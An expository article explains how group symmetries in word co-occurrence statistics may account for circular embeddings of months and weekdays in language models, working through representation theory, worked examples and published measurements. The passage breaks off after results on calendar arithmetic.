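# Do natural-language concepts have group symmetries that explain their geometry in language models?

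## What it means for a group to act on words, and why that would shape embeddings

A language model handles words as vectors, which are lists of numbers. It learns one vector, called an embedding, for each word in its vocabulary. As it processes a passage, it computes further vectors, called activations, for each word in its context, layer by layer. Researchers treat all these vectors as points in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions and study how the points are arranged. Words with related meanings tend to sit close together, and some families of words form definite shapes, the best known of which is a circle. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports that the days of the week and the months of the year lie on circles, in calendar order, inside the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Both models had learned only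 to predict the next word of ordinary text, a task that does not specify that days or months repeat in a cycle.

One explanation comes from representation theory, the branch of mathematics that studies symmetry using matrices. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) measured how often the names of two months appear near each other in Wikipedia and found that this depends mainly on how many months lie between them. They proved that statistics of this kind put words on circles in simple embedding models. Later the same year, in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extended the proof from cycles to symmetry groups in general. They proved that if the statistics of a family of words stay the same under a group, the group determines which components make up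 the embeddings. The theorem does not establish how many families of words in real language meet this condition.

### Groups and actions

A group is a set of operations that you can combine and reverse. The standard example is the set of shifts that move a month forward by 0 to 11 places. Combining any two of these shifts gives another shift in the set. For example, a shift of 5 followed by a shift of 9 has the same effect as a shift of 2. The shift of 0 does nothing, and for every shift there is one in the set that undoes it (7 undoes 5). The definition also requires that in a chain of three operations, you can combine either the first two or the last two first and get the same result. Mathematicians call this group of shifts the cyclic group Z₁₂. The order of the shifts doesn't affect the result, but order matters in some other groups, such as the turns and flips of a square, where turning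 and then flipping generally gives a different result from flipping and then turning.

A group action on a set of words is a rule by which each operation in the group sends each word to a word in the set. The operation that does nothing must leave every word unchanged, and applying two operations in turn must have the same effect as applying their combination. The orbit of a word is the set of all words the operations can send it to. The orbit of January under the twelve shifts is all twelve months. If the group contains only the shifts of 0, 3, 6 and 9, the orbit is January, April, July and October.

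An action is transitive if it has a single orbit, meaning that for any two words, some operation carries one to the other. It is free if no operation except the do-nothing one leaves any word in place. The action of the twelve shifts on the months is both. If we add a reflection that swaps spring and autumn to the shifts of the four seasons, the action is no longer free, because the reflection leaves summer and winter in place. When an action is free and transitive, exactly one operation leads from any given word to any other, and the words match the operations one to one once we pick a starting word. Such a set is called a torsor, which Storan and colleagues describe as "a group that has forgotten its identity element". They also prove that the choice of starting word does not affect the embeddings, so starting the year in March gives the same result as starting it in January.

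A group action on words is easy to define. Any twelve words, even unrelated ones like "sofa" and "irony", can be arranged in a ring and shifted around it. An action becomes interesting when it preserves something, and it can preserve meaning without preserving patterns of word use.

Shifting every month forward by one preserves the relation "is the month after", because March follows February just as February follows January. The shift doesn't preserve everything about the months (only December contains Christmas), so a symmetry of meaning is always relative to a chosen relation. Word statistics can also have a symmetry. The statistics of a family of words are invariant under a group if every pair of words keeps the same degree of association when any operation in the group moves both words. For the months, this means that January and February must appear together to the same degree as June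 and July.

Karkada and colleagues expect symmetry of meaning to carry over to counts from text, so that no month should stand out in text if all have equivalent places in the calendar. This is a reasonable guess, but it can fail. "May" has as regular a place in the calendar as any other month, but most occurrences of the string are the verb. In the Wikipedia sample that Storan and colleagues used, the string appeared 19,115 times, about six times as often as the other months, and their predictions fitted better after they filtered out the verb.

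### From word counts to embeddings

Stating the invariance exactly takes a measure of association. Let P(x) be the probability of meeting word x in a text, and P(x, y) the probability of meeting x and y together within a window of some fixed number of words. If words fell independently of one another, P(x, y) would equal P(x)P(y). The normalized co-occurrence matrix, M*, records the departure from that baseline:

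M*(x, y) = [P(x, y) − P(x)P(y)] / ½[P(x, y) + P(x)P(y)]

An entry of 0 means that two words appear together as often as chance predicts. Pairs that appear three times as often as chance predicts get 1, pairs that appear a third as often get −1, and all entries lie between −2 and 2. When the frequency is not far from chance, M* nearly equals the logarithm of the ratio P(x, y)/P(x)P(y), an older measure that linguists call pointwise mutual information. Invariance under a group means that M*(g·x, g·y) = M*(x, y) for every operation g and all words x and y in the family. On a cycle, this reduces the matrix to a kernel, a function that gives the association of two words from their separation alone.

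The link from this matrix to embeddings runs through word2vec, an algorithm from 2013. Word2vec aligns the vectors of words that occur near each other and pushes apart the vectors of words that it pairs at random. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, analysed a simplified version. They replaced the training objective with a polynomial that approximates it when the vectors are small, and they set the weights on word pairs so that the algebra comes out clean. Completing the square then turns training into a plain fitting problem: choose the embeddings so that the inner product of the vectors for x and y comes as close as possible to M*(x, y), in total squared error over all pairs. (An inner product multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results.)

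A few hundred dimensions cannot match a table for tens of thousands of words exactly. The Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, a standard result of linear algebra, identifies the best approximation, and it does so in terms of eigenvectors. An eigenvector of M* is a list with one number per word which multiplication by M* merely rescales; the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. The best d-dimensional embedding keeps the d eigenvectors v with the largest eigenvalues λ and gives word x the coordinates

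√λ₁ v₁(x), √λ₂ v₂(x), …, √λ_d v_d(x)

The square roots appear because an inner product multiplies two embeddings, which restores λ. The simplified model learns these directions one at a time, each in a time roughly inversely proportional to its eigenvalue. On 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia, its embeddings and learning curve closely resembled those of real word2vec, which is the main reason to trust the simplification.

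The theory doesn't fit the embeddings perfectly. Inner products of a single set of vectors can reproduce only positive eigenvalues, but Karkada and colleagues reported in 2026 that M* has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones on Wikipedia. Word2vec usually keeps two vectors per word, one for the word itself and one for its role as context, and then the embeddings follow the absolute values of the eigenvalues. As Karkada and colleagues apply it, the theory roughly predicts the frequencies and relative sizes of the components but tends to get the overall scale wrong.

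A second complication is that a model compresses the table for its whole vocabulary, of which the twelve-by-twelve block for the months is a tiny part. The inner products among the months depend on that block alone if the embeddings have enough dimensions, but with fewer, other words contribute. When Karkada and colleagues reset every association between two months to chance level, 1,000-dimensional embeddings still showed the months in a circle, because words like "ski" and "beach" also carry information about the season.

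### Why invariance constrains the geometry

The central step of the argument takes only a few lines. Each operation g shuffles the words, and one can write a shuffle as a permutation matrix Q, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying a list of numbers by Q moves the number that belonged to x over to g·x. If M* is invariant, then shuffling a list and applying M* gives the same result as applying M* and shuffling afterwards:

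Q M* = M* Q

If v is an eigenvector of M* with eigenvalue λ, then M* (Q v) = Q M* v = λ (Q v), so the shuffled list Q v is also an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ. The eigenvectors that share an eigenvalue therefore span a space that every operation of the group maps to itself.

Spaces like that split into irreducible representations, or irreps. An irrep is a space of vectors that every operation maps into itself and that contains no smaller space with the same property, apart from zero. A finite group has a finite list of irreps, known in advance. For shifts on a cycle, in real coordinates, there are three kinds. The first is the constant list, which gives every word the same number. The second, which exists only if the number of words is even, is the alternating list +1, −1, +1, −1, .... Every other irrep is built from a sine and a cosine that fit a whole number of times into the cycle. A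 shift turns the cosine into a mixture of cosine and sine, so the two belong to the same irrep and must share an eigenvalue. Plotting one against the other puts the words on a circle.

(Engels and colleagues also write of "irreducible" features, in a different sense. Theirs are features that one cannot split into statistically independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. Neither property implies the other.)

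Storan and colleagues prove the general version. Once one chooses axes in an irrep of dimension d, each operation of the group becomes a d-by-d matrix. Suppose a finite group of n operations acts freely and transitively on n words and leaves M* invariant. Then, after subtracting the family's average embedding, each coordinate of a word's embedding is √(λd/n) times an entry in the irrep matrix of the operation that takes the starting word to that word. This holds up to a rotation of all the embeddings together and a conversion from complex to real numbers. Each eigenvalue λ occurs at least d times. The eigenvalues come from a generalised Fourier transform of the kernel, so they depend on the corpus, and they determine which components are large and which are lost when the embedding has too few dimensions. For cycles, the theorem reduces to the 2026 Fourier result. For musical chords, it gives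 interleaved rings. For stars, a variant of the theorem for actions that are transitive but not free gives spherical harmonics.

### The four seasons by hand

To illustrate this with invented values for the four seasons, suppose each season has an association of 1 with itself, 0.2 with each of its two neighbours and −0.4 with its opposite.

| | spring | summer | autumn | winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
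| spring | 1 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| summer | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| autumn | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| winter | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1 |

Shifting every season by one place leaves the table unchanged. The constant list (1, 1, 1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.0, because every row sums to 1 + 0.2 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.0. It gives all four seasons the same coordinate, so subtracting the average removes it.

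The list (1, 0, −1, 0) sets spring against autumn. The row for spring gives 1 + 0.4 = 1.4, the row for autumn gives −1.4, and the other two rows give 0, so the eigenvalue is 1.4. Shifting the list by one place gives (0, 1, 0, −1), which sets summer against winter and, by the argument above, must also have eigenvalue 1.4. The alternating list (1, −1, 1, −1) has eigenvalue 1 − 0.2 − 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2.

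Scaling each list to length one and multiplying it by the square root of its eigenvalue gives the embedding. In the first two coordinates, spring is at (0.84, 0), summer at (0, 0.84), autumn at (−0.84, 0) and winter at (0, −0.84), so the four points lie on a circle in seasonal order. The alternating list adds a third coordinate of 0.22 for spring and autumn and −0.22 for summer and winter, so the points are not quite in one plane.

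The numbers in the table can change without breaking its symmetry. In a corpus full of equinoxes and solstices, for example, opposite seasons might go together, with an association of 0.4 for opposites and −0.3 for neighbours. The pair of waves then has eigenvalue 0.6 and the alternating list has 2.0, so the leading dimension of the embedding groups spring with autumn and summer with winter, and a plot of the first two dimensions would not show the circle. Symmetry determines the possible components, but for the circle to dominate, the association must also fall off suitably with distance, as it happens to do for the calendar.

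### Measuring an imperfect symmetry

Counts from real text never satisfy the condition exactly. Storan and colleagues therefore sort the entries of M* into classes that the group says should be equal, replace every entry by the average of its class, and ask how much of the variation is left. With m for the mean of all entries, and m_c and n_c for the mean and size of class c, the share explained by symmetry is

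R² = Σ_c n_c (m_c − m)² / Σ_x,y (M*(x, y) − m)²

An R² of 1 means exact invariance, and a value near 1 indicates an approximate symmetry, where the action changes the statistics only a little. The reported value for the months is 0.87.

R² can be high even when the associations between neighbouring pairs differ widely. If we raise the association of spring with summer to 0.5 in the first table of seasons, lower that of winter with spring to −0.1, and leave the rest unchanged, the average over neighbours is still 0.2 and R² is 0.92. Much of that comes from the diagonal, where every season has association 1 with itself. Over the off-diagonal entries alone, R² is 0.73.

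The size of the group also affects R². A group that contains only the do-nothing operation averages nothing, so it always scores 1. A value of R² therefore means little without knowing how many free numbers the averaging leaves (7 instead of 78 for the twelve months) and what random relabellings of the same words would score. Storan and colleagues tried 2,000 random relabellings of their chords, and none scored close to the true labelling.

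### Four tests for a family of words

A group symmetry fully explains the geometry of a family of words only if it passes four tests, of meaning, statistics, geometry and use. First, every group operation must preserve some relation between the words' meanings, such as "comes next". Second, the statistics of text must stay at least approximately the same when the group acts on the words. Third, the learned geometry must contain the group's irreps, with the relative sizes that the kernel predicts. Fourth, the model must compute with that geometry.

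A family of concepts can pass a test for geometric shape and fail a test for whether the model uses that shape. Engels and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Hanna and colleagues that the numbers from 0 to 100 form a U-shape inside a language model, but this shape turned out to play no causal part in the model's answers. For weekdays and months, Engels and colleagues intervened on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and concluded that these models do use the circles for calendar arithmetic.

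The test of geometry is also harder to pass with some kinds of vector than with others. Storan and colleagues compute their word embeddings directly from the eigenvectors of M*. If M* has the symmetry, algebra guarantees that these embeddings show the irreps, so a good match only reconfirms the result of the test of statistics. The test of geometry is more informative when the vectors come from a separately trained model.

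The theorem concerns word embeddings, so it does not directly apply to the activations of large language models. Storan and colleagues say that applying it there rests on an empirical premise. To analyze star names in language models, they replaced M* with the table of inner products between activations and checked whether that table has the symmetry. If it does, irreps follow by the same algebra, but this argument no longer involves text statistics, and a separate one is needed to connect them to the geometry. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) supplies part of that connection. It notes that accounts based on co-occurrence usually describe a static geometry and derive it in simple models, then reports a strong correlation between co-occurrence and a corpus-level summary of attention, the mechanism by which a model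 moves information between words. This would help to explain why co-occurrence seems to matter so much in real models, but it is only a correlation, and the step from embeddings to activations needs fresh evidence in each case.

### The sceptical view

An obvious objection is that months are unusual, because most meaning is hierarchical, relational or graded. An owl is a bird and a bird is an animal, but no reversible operation takes "owl" to "bird", "bird" to "animal", and so on indefinitely. Paris is to France as Rome is to Italy, but this relation pairs cities with countries and doesn't obviously form a cycle. "Warm" lies between "cool" and "hot", and there are only a few words for anything hotter. On a finite list of years, "next year" is at best a partial symmetry, because the last year has no successor on the list. On this view, the cyclic families are a small and unrepresentative set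 that gets attention because it makes good figures.

Storan and colleagues concede much of this. They call invariance "a strong structural property that many word families will simply not have", and they chose their three cases because the statistics demonstrably had it. For the stars, they also chose the texts, keeping 4 astronomy books out of 24. Because of this selection, the three successes show that the mechanism can operate, but not how often it does.

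A structure can have a group without having a cycle, contrary to what the sceptic assumes. Early in 2026, Karkada and colleagues listed the geometry of hierarchies as unexplained. By May, *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) had derived it from the same matrix M*, assuming that the association of two words depends only on the number of steps between them in a tree of categories. Under that assumption, M* stays the same if the two branches below any node are swapped, for example if everything under "plant" is exchanged, position for position, with everything under "animal". Those swaps form a group. Relations may have one too. In the model from *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Karkada and colleagues, 2025), yes-or-no attributes such as gender govern co-occurrence, and the eigenvectors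 assign plus to one value and minus to the other, much like the alternating list for the seasons.

The dispute therefore comes down to how well the symmetry fits and whether it explains the geometry. The swaps require branches of the same shape, and Nava and Wyart tested their theory on perfectly regular subtrees that they extracted from WordNet, a large dictionary of word relations. In a tree, the rule that association depends on distance already fixes the geometry, and it isn't clear that mentioning the swaps adds anything. A sceptic could raise the same objection about the months, where the shift and the distance rule go together. A defender would have to reply that the group lets us predict which eigenvalues must coincide and which functions can appear before anyone has measured the kernel.

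## Months of the year

The months are the best natural-language candidate for a group symmetry, because twelve words divide a cycle into nearly equal steps with nothing left over. Shifting every month by the same number of steps preserves the relation "comes next", and people readily treat the year as a ring. In *Where Are the Months?*, Laeng and Hofseth (2019) asked 76,922 Norwegians to mark December and March on a circle. Most put December between 11 and 12 o'clock and March just before 3. The survey supplied the circle, so it doesn't show how many would have drawn one unprompted. About half of the respondents went on to a longer questionnaire, in which 75% pictured the months running clockwise and 19% anticlockwise.

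Co-occurrence counts don't determine which way the months run either. They record how often two words appear near each other, regardless of which comes first. If the counts are also invariant under the twelve shifts, each month has the same count with the month two ahead as with the month two behind. The counts are then invariant under reflections of the calendar too, such as the one that swaps February with December and leaves January and July in place. Reflections reverse the order of the months, so the statistics have more symmetry than the meaning does, and an embedding built from them contains the ring but doesn't show which direction around it is forward in time.

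### How an interval becomes a set of circles

Karkada and colleagues assume that P(x, y) equals P(x)P(y) times a function of the interval between months x and y. They checked this on a 2023 copy of English Wikipedia, about 2.7 billion words after cleaning, by counting pairs up to 16 words apart and giving closer pairs more weight. The entries of M* for different months lie close to a single falling curve when plotted against the interval.

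If the assumption holds exactly, each row of the months' table is the row above it moved one place along, and the last entry wraps round to the front. Mathematicians call such a matrix circulant. Its eigenvectors are the sines and cosines already described, and the kernel determines only the eigenvalues, through its discrete Fourier transform. With C(d) for the association of two months d places apart, the wave that completes k cycles in a year has the eigenvalue

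λ_k = C(0) + 2C(1) cos(30°k) + 2C(2) cos(60°k) + … + 2C(5) cos(150°k) + C(6) cos(180°k)

If January is month 0, month m then has, for each k from 1 to 5, the pair of coordinates

√(λ_k/6) · (cos(30°km), sin(30°km))

The months form a circle of radius √(λ_k/6) in each of five separate planes. On the once-a-year circle, consecutive months are 30° apart. On the twice-a-year circle they are 60° apart, so January and July land on the same point. The alternating wave (k = 6) adds one more coordinate, which separates odd months from even ones.

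A three-dimensional plot of the months usually shows the once-a-year circle, with one wave of the twice-a-year circle as its height. The height rises and falls twice around the ring, bending it into a saddle shape that researchers have named after the Pringle crisp.

### Why the once-a-year circle is the largest

The Fourier argument allows any order of sizes. To predict the order, Karkada and colleagues needed the shape of the kernel, and they found that an exponential fits the months well. They scale the year to run from −1 to 1, so that its length is 2 and neighbouring months are 1/6 apart, and write

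C(Δx) = Σ_n exp(−|Δx + 2n|/σ)

where n runs over all whole numbers and σ sets how quickly the association fades. The sum is there because a mention of January near April might refer to the January before it, the January after it, or one further off. For a finely divided year, the amplitude of the wave with n cycles is

a_n = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

which shrinks as n grows and, for fast waves, shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. The reason is visible in the formula for λ_k. A slow wave gives neighbouring months almost the same number, so the strong associations between neighbours all add to its eigenvalue. A fast wave gives neighbours opposite signs, and the same associations subtract.

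For twelve points, if each extra month multiplies the association by q, the eigenvalue λ_k is exactly proportional to (1 − q²)/(1 − 2q cos(30°k) + q²). If the association halves every month, the eigenvalues for one to five cycles a year are 1.95, 1.00, 0.60, 0.43 and 0.35, and the eigenvalue for the alternating wave is 0.33. The once-a-year circle then has a radius 1.4 times that of the twice-a-year circle. A slower decay increases this ratio. If the decay is very fast, all the circles are nearly the same size and no single plane shows the calendar clearly.

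The exponential fails only for a month's association with itself. Karkada and colleagues point out that this error, which is on the diagonal, adds the same amount to every eigenvalue and so cannot change their order. But it does change their ratios, and therefore the relative radii.

They also computed embeddings for 365 dates by treating phrases like "January 1" as single words. These embeddings should have the same waves as the months, plus many faster ones. Plotting one component against another gave Lissajous curves, the looping figures traced by two coordinates that oscillate at different rates, and these matched the predicted curves. The circle of months also appears in the activations of Google's language model Gemma 2 2B when the prompt is "The month of the year is" followed by a month. Algebra guarantees the predicted geometry for embeddings computed from M*, but not for Gemma's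 activations.

### How close the real months come

Storan and colleagues published the most detailed numbers, using text8, a sample of about 17 million words of Wikipedia in which each month appears around 3,000 times. The seven numbers of their averaged kernel explain 87% of the variance in the table (R² = 0.87).

They then compared the positions that the averaged kernel predicts with the embeddings computed from the raw table, using the four largest components. The cosine between a month's predicted and actual vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, averaged 0.96 over the months. With the month labels shuffled, it averaged 0.35 rather than zero because the procedure first rotates each predicted plane to best fit the data, which raises the cosine even when the prediction is wrong. The median angle between neighbouring months was 31° on the once-a-year circle and 66° on the twice-a-year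 circle, against predictions of 30° and 60°. Since these embeddings are computed directly from M*, the 0.96 adds little evidence beyond the R².

The eigenvalues give a stricter check. Under exact symmetry, the sine and cosine of the same wave would have equal eigenvalues. On text8, the eigenvalues are 2.17 and 1.59 for the once-a-year pair, and 0.88 and 0.76 for the twice-a-year pair. Coordinates scale with the square root of the eigenvalue, so the once-a-year circle is stretched into an ellipse about 17% longer than it is wide, and the twice-a-year one is about 8% longer. The eigenvectors are closer to what exact symmetry would give. Between 86% and 99% of each eigenvector's squared length lies in the plane of a single wave, compared with an average of 17% for a random direction.

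Part of the splitting must be noise, because estimates of two equal eigenvalues from a finite sample almost always differ, even if the underlying probabilities are perfectly symmetric. The rest reflects real differences between parts of the year. To a first approximation, the once-a-year pair splits only if the strength of association varies twice a year, for example if pairs of months centred on midwinter and midsummer are more tightly associated than pairs centred on spring and autumn. A simple contrast between a strongly associated winter and a weakly associated summer would leave the pair equal. Measuring the gap in a larger corpus would help separate noise from real asymmetry, because the noise would shrink and the asymmetry would remain.

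### May

May breaks the symmetry badly because "may" is also a common verb. To isolate the month in text8, which spells out digits as words, Storan and colleagues kept an occurrence only if it came right after a digit, right before two digits, or next to another month. This left 3,129 occurrences (16.4%), a count in line with those of the other months. The average cosine between prediction and embedding rose from 0.90 to 0.96.

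Averaging over the two senses of "may" weakens the month's associations with other months. Suppose the month appears near "April" three times as often as chance predicts, which gives an entry of 1 in M*, and the verb appears near "April" exactly as often as chance predicts. The ratio for the string is the average of the two senses' ratios, weighted by how common each sense is: 0.164 × 3 + 0.836 × 1 = 1.33. The entry falls from 1 to 0.28. Every association between May and another month shrinks towards zero in the same way, so the point for May moves off the ring.

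The filter somewhat biases the measurement of how often May occurs near other months, because it selects occurrences of May partly by whether another month is next to them. Karkada and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving May out when they computed the axes of their plots.

The string "May" breaks the symmetry because it doesn't always mean the month, but a model that uses context can correct for this. When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B only the names of the months, May was off the circle in every layer. When they put the phrase "The month of the year is" before each name, the distortion faded over the layers. So the shifts act on the months as meanings, and on the strings only to the extent that each string reliably refers to its month. The theorems about word embeddings don't capture this distinction, because a word embedding gives each string one vector.

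### Removing the months from each other's company

The hardest result for the simple account to explain is from Karkada and colleagues' own deletion experiment. They reset every association between two months to chance level, but the circle survived. The months kept their calendar order, and the inner products between them came close to the original associations that had been deleted.

The deletion fills the months' block of M* with zeros. The block is then invariant under all 479 million rearrangements of the months, not just the twelve shifts. It therefore can't determine the months' order, which must come from the rest of the table.

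Karkada and colleagues explain this with a model in which the time of year, t, is a hidden variable behind many words. Each word i has a season tᵢ when it is most common:

P(i | t) = P(i) [1 + g(t − tᵢ)]

The function g has its peak at zero, falls off equally on both sides, and averages to zero over the year. "Ski" would have its tᵢ in winter and "beach" in summer. Assume that, once the season is fixed, words occur independently of one another. Multiplying the probabilities of two words and averaging over the year removes the terms with a single g, which leaves

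P(i, j) = P(i)P(j) [1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)]

where K(Δ) is the average over the year of g(u)g(u + Δ). The association of two words now depends only on how far apart their seasons are. In the earlier argument this was an assumption. If g is a plain cosine of height a, K is a cosine of height a²/2, and the once-a-year circle dominates. Words with sharper peaks supply the faster waves.

If the N seasonal words are evenly spread over the year, the table of associations among them is circulant too. Its leading eigenvalues, and the gaps between them, grow in proportion to N, but deleting the months' associations with each other always changes only 144 entries. With enough seasonal words, the deletion therefore hardly changes the leading eigenvectors, which are waves, and each month's associations with words such as "ski" and "beach" determine its position on them. The effect depends on compression, and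 this experiment represented 25,000 words in 1,000 dimensions.

Words in real vocabularies differ in many ways besides season, and Karkada and colleagues extended the model to include yes-or-no attributes, such as whether a word is singular or plural. If these attributes affect co-occurrence independently of the season, they occupy dimensions perpendicular to those of the seasonal waves, and the months still form a circle in the seasonal dimensions.

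To test the idea, they kept only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again with zeros between the months. This recovered the order of the months, but using the number words "one" to "seventeen" did not. The result is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because they chose the seasonal words by how well each word's links to the months followed a yearly wave, which already uses the calendar order. Better evidence is that adding more randomly chosen words also reduced the error, though more slowly.

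### The symmetry of the words and the symmetry of the year

In the latent-season model, the group acts on time, and rotating the year by any amount leaves the model's assumptions unchanged. The months are twelve evenly spaced samples of the year, so a one-month rotation takes each month to another month, and the months inherit a group action from the year. Most seasonal words don't inherit one. For example, a one-month shift takes "Christmas" to late January, where English has no word for an equivalent holiday. The seasonal vocabulary as a whole therefore has no group action in the strict sense, but the model still predicts where the words' representations should lie.

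This suggests that the symmetry is primarily a property of the year, and that the months share it because they divide the year evenly. The deletion experiment also supports this. But the year's symmetry is itself an idealization. The model assumes that every seasonal word has the same g and that the words' seasons are evenly spread. Neither is likely to be true of English, where "Christmas" must peak far more sharply than "winter". With an uneven spread, the leading eigenvectors would be distorted waves. The months would probably still form a closed loop in the right order, but with unequal steps and unpaired eigenvalues.

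A closed loop seems to need only that association falls off smoothly with distance around a ring, so a sceptic could argue that the loop isn't evidence of symmetry. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, base their account on distance in this way. They require similarity to fall with distance only between nearby points, and they find a circular notion of distance plausible for dates. Symmetry adds equal spacing and the pairing of eigenvalues. In text8 the spacing is very nearly equal, but the two once-a-year eigenvalues differ by about 30% of their average. The group therefore explains something about the months beyond the loop itself, though less exactly than the plots of neat circles suggest.

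### The same statistics without a circle

Whether a model learns the circle also depends on how many dimensions it has. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders, networks that compress their input through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. Each input recorded which of 10,000 words appeared in a passage of Wikipedia text. When the narrow layer has fewer dimensions than there are words, the words' vectors must overlap, so the presence of one word disturbs the reconstruction of others. Earlier work had treated this interference as noise for the network to filter out.

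Prieto and colleagues found that overlap between the directions of words can help reconstruct them when the words are correlated. In their network with a 1,000-dimensional narrow layer, the months form a circle, and "Christmas" points in the direction of the months it occurs with. The reconstruction of "Christmas" on its own reaches only about 0.2, against a target of 1, but "December" raises it when both words are in the text. When all twelve months are present, their contributions nearly cancel because evenly spaced points on a circle add up to zero. We would also expect "Christmas" to have this position if the circle represents the year and the months are only some of the words on it.

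With more dimensions, the autoencoder gradually stops arranging the months in a circle and makes them perpendicular to each other. A simpler experiment shows the stages. It uses twelve artificial "months" whose correlations are cyclic by construction, and their statistics stay the same as the number of dimensions changes. With fewer than six dimensions, the network learns the circle. From six to ten, it arranges the months in opposite pairs, each pair on its own axis, and by twelve every month has its own axis.

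This is consistent with the representation theory. Twelve perpendicular vectors of equal length are as symmetric under the shifts as a circle is, and so are six opposite pairs whose members are six months apart. Perpendicular months contain all the waves in equal strength, and the opposite pairs contain those with one, three and five cycles a year. Symmetry allows all three shapes, and which one a network learns depends on its capacity and training. Prieto and colleagues found that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, favours the arrangements that exploit correlation. Developers commonly train language models with weight decay, which may help to explain why these models have circles.

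Circles can also arise without co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers modulo 113 on data in which no two numbers were correlated. It still placed the numbers on circles, because sines and cosines are useful for computing the sum. A circle of months in a large language model could in principle have either origin, since the model sees both seasonal text and questions about dates. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) report in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B represents months on a circle at its input but answers questions like "what month is six months after August?" through base-10 addition, with neurons it also uses for ordinary numbers. In that model, at least, the statistics of seasonal text seem to explain the circle better than the needs of calendar arithmetic do.

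## Weekdays, and arithmetic on the calendar

The weekdays form a more regular cycle than the months. Months last between 28 and 31 days, but every weekday lasts one day, and leap years don't interrupt the sequence. The shifts of 0 to 6 days form the cyclic group Z₇, and they preserve the relation "is the day after" exactly. Because seven is prime, repeating any nonzero shift reaches every weekday. So if the weekdays are exactly symmetric under one nonzero shift, they are symmetric under all of them, whereas the months could be symmetric only under shifts by multiples of three months.

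If the text statistics are invariant under these shifts, the weekdays should lie on three circles, one for each of the waves that complete one, two and three cycles a week. On the one-cycle circle, neighbouring days should be 51.4° apart, a seventh of a full turn.

### Weekends, Mondays and Fridays

The shifts preserve the order of the days but not their place in the working week. Moving Saturday and Sunday forward by one day gives Sunday and Monday, and only a shift of 0 keeps the weekend where it is. Ellis, Wiseman and Jenkins (2015) showed in *Mental Representations of Weekdays* that a day's place in the working week affects how people think about it. In an online survey, they asked people which day it felt like. In an ordinary week, 37.5% of the 502 respondents named the wrong day. The share was 65.6% on Tuesdays and 20.0% on Sundays. If people thought of all seven days in equivalent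 ways, these rates would be about the same.

Errors were less common the further they were from the correct day, roughly as a cyclic kernel requires. About 74% of wrong answers were one day off, 16% were two days off, and 10% were three days off. But the following week began with a public holiday in Britain and some other countries, where the share of wrong answers rose to 52.2%. Most of those answers were the day before the correct one, so Monday felt like Sunday and Tuesday like Monday. People seem to keep track of the week partly by when they start work.

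Ellis and colleagues also timed 65 students as they said what day it was. The students took about 0.6 seconds on Mondays and Fridays, and 1.4 seconds on Wednesdays. These times are roughly consistent with a different symmetry, the reflection that keeps Wednesday in place and swaps Tuesday with Thursday, Monday with Friday, and Sunday with Saturday. But the reflection fails for mood, because people's associations rose from strongly negative for Monday through the week to strongly positive for Friday.

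None of this shows whether text statistics have the cyclic symmetry. Google searches in the same study found fewer occurrences of the midweek days in webpages and books, but M* corrects for how common each word is, so lower counts alone don't break the invariance. The invariance would fail if, for example, Saturday and Sunday were much more strongly associated than Tuesday and Wednesday. That seems likely, but checking it requires a seven-by-seven table of M*, whose 28 separate entries would reduce to 4 distinct values under exact symmetry. None of the studies discussed here reports such a table, so the weekdays have no counterpart to the R² of 0.87 for the months.

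### A search that turned up the week

Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle without specifying weekdays in advance. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn a large dictionary of directions and rewrite each activation as a sum of only a few of them. An autoencoder tends to cover a circle with many similar directions, so they grouped similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the resulting shapes. In GPT-2, the activations rebuilt from one group formed the circle of weekdays.

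They also scored how "irreducible" each group was, in their statistical sense, using two-dimensional views of the data. For the first score, they rotated the axes through every angle to find the one at which knowing one coordinate helped least in predicting the other. On a circle, the coordinates are dependent at every angle, because knowing one narrows the other down to at most two values. For the second score, they looked for the narrow straight band that contained the largest share of the points. A large share suggests a mixture of simpler features that are rarely active together. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the weekdays ranked ninth on the two scores combined.

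A lopsided loop with unequal steps could also score well, as could one with the days in the wrong order. In an appendix, Engels and colleagues considered a definition closer to the one in group theory, based on whether a computation can be split up. They didn't make it their main definition because it requires choosing a set of prompts first, which rules out an open-ended search.

The search gives some idea of how common such shapes are. In Mistral 7B, the researchers inspected roughly 2,000 groups by eye and found circles for the days and the months, but no other feature that was both obviously interesting and clearly irreducible. They couldn't tell whether few others exist or their method had missed them, especially those that need more than two dimensions.

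### Having a circle and using it

GPT-2 represents the weekdays in a circle but can't do arithmetic with them. Engels and colleagues gave three models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", pairing each day with each number of days from one to seven. GPT-2 got 8 of the 49 right, about as many as it would by guessing. Mistral 7B got 31 and Llama 3 8B got 29. On the 144 equivalent questions about months, GPT-2 got 10, Mistral 125 and Llama 143.

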